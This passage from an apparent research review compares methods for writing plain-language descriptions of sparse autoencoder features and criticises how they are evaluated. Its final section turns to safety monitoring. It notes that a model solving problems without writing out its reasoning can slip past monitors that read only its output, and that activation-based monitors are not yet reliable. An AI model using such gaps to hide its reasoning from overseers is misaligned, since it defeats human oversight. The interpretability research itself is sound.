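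$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training has three steps:

1. The describer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features.
2. For each of several thousand other features, it writes six candidate descriptions. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the highest activation on any of the four is the candidate's score.
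3. The describer learns to prefer the best candidate over one that scored at least 15% lower, if there is one. The second and third steps then run once more with the improved describer.

The main test uses a measure from *SAGE*, the share of ten new texts that activate the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. The researchers also had a language model write five texts that should activate the feature strongly and five that should activate it weakly, and compared the average activations. These are the results for 300 features that the describer had not seen, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

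| Writer of the description | Texts above half the maximum | Average, "high" texts | Average, "low" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0% | 19.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 26.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 24.7 | 0.7 |
| Trained describer | 46.1% | 28.7 | 0.5 |

The trained describer had the highest share in all six combinations of model and layer, beating the next best by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. It was also far ahead of the default descriptions it had first learned from, so it must have learned something from the activation scores. But switching to a stronger general-purpose writer gave most of the improvement in the table.

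The researchers present the gap in activation between the "high" and "low" texts as a test of specificity. However, their prompt asks for low texts that are "completely unrelated" to the description. Nearly any feature is inactive on unrelated text, and the average activation of 0.5 on the low texts confirms only that. The gap therefore nearly equals the activation on the high texts. Low texts that almost fit the description would test specificity much better.

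Both the training and the main test penalize a description that is too broad, as FADE's clarity measure does. But the training signal is more lenient than the test because it counts only the best of four texts. If each text has a 30% chance of activating the feature strongly, at least one of the four will do so 76% of the time.

Neither the training nor the main test penalizes a description that is too narrow. If a feature fires on all color words, the description "magenta" would get a perfect score, because texts about magenta would activate the feature. For one feature, the describer's attempts went from naval ships and their specifications, which scored zero, to shipbuilding and commissioning "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", which scored 100%. The latter may well be the right description, but it would have scored the same if the feature also fired on merchant ships.

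The researchers noticed a related trade-off when they varied the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. With more candidates, the descriptions produced activating text more reliably but matched the feature's effect on the model's output less well. They suggest that choosing the candidate with the highest activation narrows the meaning.

A test with people provides better evidence that the descriptions work on real text. Three annotators read a description and two similar passages, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it, and chose the one they thought would activate it. They were right 87% of the time with the trained describer's descriptions, 81% with Claude's and 62% with the default ones, where guessing gives 50%. With 50 features, the trained describer's lead over the default descriptions is convincing, but its lead over Claude is too small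 to be sure of. These results apply only to strong activations.

The preference training in the second step also excluded features if no candidate produced a sufficiently high activation or if the candidates' scores differed by less than 10%. The describer therefore got no feedback on features that none of its candidates could activate. The 300 test features were not filtered this way, so their scores still reflect such difficult features.

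### Reading the direction alone

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, take a similar approach without the feedback. They add a feature's decoder direction to the last few tokens of a prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and train the model's later layers to complete the sentence with the feature's Neuronpedia description. The trained model describes each feature in at most 15 tokens, without example passages. Producing a description therefore takes very little compute, but the length limit leaves little room for exceptions.

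They used Gemma 3 and SAEs with about 262,000 features. Before training, they looked at 200 random features from layer 31 of the largest model. For 155, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. So only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate description.

A language model then filtered the features, keeping those with consistent examples and a specific description that fitted at least seven eighths of those examples. The researchers trained and tested only on these features. Their best model agreed with Neuronpedia's description on 52% of the test features that passed the ordinary filter and 56% of those that passed a stricter one. It reached 81% on a set of features from the start of the dictionary, which the SAE's Matryoshka training favors. Without training, it agreed on less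 than 3%.

These percentages are weak evidence about a typical feature. If the hand-checked sample is representative, this kind of filtering keeps roughly one feature in nine, and nobody has tested the descriptions of the rest. The filter improved the training set, since without it the model would have learned from many wrong descriptions. But an unfiltered test set would have been more informative, if the test measured activations rather than agreement with an existing description.

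Agreement is also a loose standard. The judge counted two descriptions as agreeing if they were synonyms, if they overlapped strongly, or if one was a broader version of the other. "Animals" would count as agreeing with "cats", although the two would have very different precision. The measure therefore can't show a gain in either sensitivity or specificity.

In some cases that Meng and colleagues selected, the new description seems better than the old one. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activated it most strongly was always "forever", and the model produced "forever". The model can also combine directions, producing "river overflow" when the researchers injected a feature for river names together with one for overflowing. This suggests that it interprets the directions and has not just memorized a list of labels. It also did well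 on a separately trained SAE with 65,000 features for the same layer, agreeing with the existing description for 64% of features under the ordinary filter.

The encoder determines when a feature fires, so a model that sees only the decoder direction cannot discover exceptions caused by absorption, such as "short" for the "starts with S" feature. It also cannot detect a threshold that keeps a feature from firing on weak instances of its concept. The describer in *SAEExplainer* has the same limitation when it describes a new feature, because it gets activation feedback only during training. Giving such a model the encoder direction and bias as well would supply the missing information, though the model might not learn to use it.

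### Is ordinary language the right medium?

All these methods assume that the right description exists and that the difficulty is finding it. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* questions the view behind this assumption, that everything a network represents breaks down into features with one clear meaning each. A feature could matter to a model's computation and still have no everyday name, because people have never needed a word for what it represents.

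The trained describers are evidence that English often has the words needed to describe a feature. "References to the Dart programming language" is ordinary English, and so are the descriptions that raised the share of strongly activating texts from 21% to 46%. Many of the original descriptions must therefore have failed because their words were poorly chosen.

The 155 features without a coherent pattern might respond to several unrelated things, or they might follow a rule that the people who inspected them had no name for. Reading a feature's strongest examples cannot show which is the case, and a new notation would help only in the second case.

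Formal patterns avoid some of the ambiguity of English. One participant in Boggust and colleagues' study took an English description of times "in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening, and left out "p.m.". Everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included it. Participants generally understood the pattern language from a short explanation and an example, although Huang and colleagues had warned in 2023 that formal languages would require special training. The participants were all AI experts, who are probably used to similar notation, so other readers might find it harder.

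However, the notation is less precise than it looks, because a field is an English word in brackets and someone still has to decide what it includes. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect it to fire on "guitarist". By adding fields, semantic regexes also lose the main advantage of wildcard patterns, which is that a program can check them on any amount of text without using a language model.

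Patterns also become hard to read when a feature has many meanings. One such pattern is a long list that includes "by", an opening parenthesis, "last", "then" and an arrow. It is nearly useless as an explanation, but it does show that the feature does not represent a single concept. A plain-language explainer might have described the same examples with a phrase such as "syntactic elements", which seems like an explanation but would match a lot of text on which the feature does not activate.

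### From single features to whole activations

Another response is to stop describing features one at a time. Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al.) turn a whole activation vector into a few paragraphs, so they don't depend on an SAE having learned clean features. The text can also be as long as the content requires.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, has moved in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier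 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Text can also be readable without being useful. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports negative results from a test of whether the text from several interpretability tools helped another AI system predict how a model would behave. Each question was about whether some property of a prompt caused a particular behavior. The text usually mentioned both the property and the behavior, but these were mostly visible in the transcript already, and the text almost never stated that one caused the other. Anthropic cautions that the test is only a proxy, since anyone able to run the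 model could find the answers by changing the prompt.

Translating whole activations also leaves the original question about single features open. A paragraph about one vector describes what the model represents on one token, whereas a feature description applies to every token, including the millions on which the feature should be inactive. Researchers who steer a model with a feature, or use one as a monitor, still need that description to be accurate.

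The new tools might help to test it. Researchers could translate a vector on which a feature fires, subtract the feature's contribution, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, and translate the vector again. If the two texts regularly differed by the same idea, that idea would be a good candidate for the description. Researchers would first have to translate the same unchanged vectors several times, because the texts can contain false claims and some of the differences would be noise.
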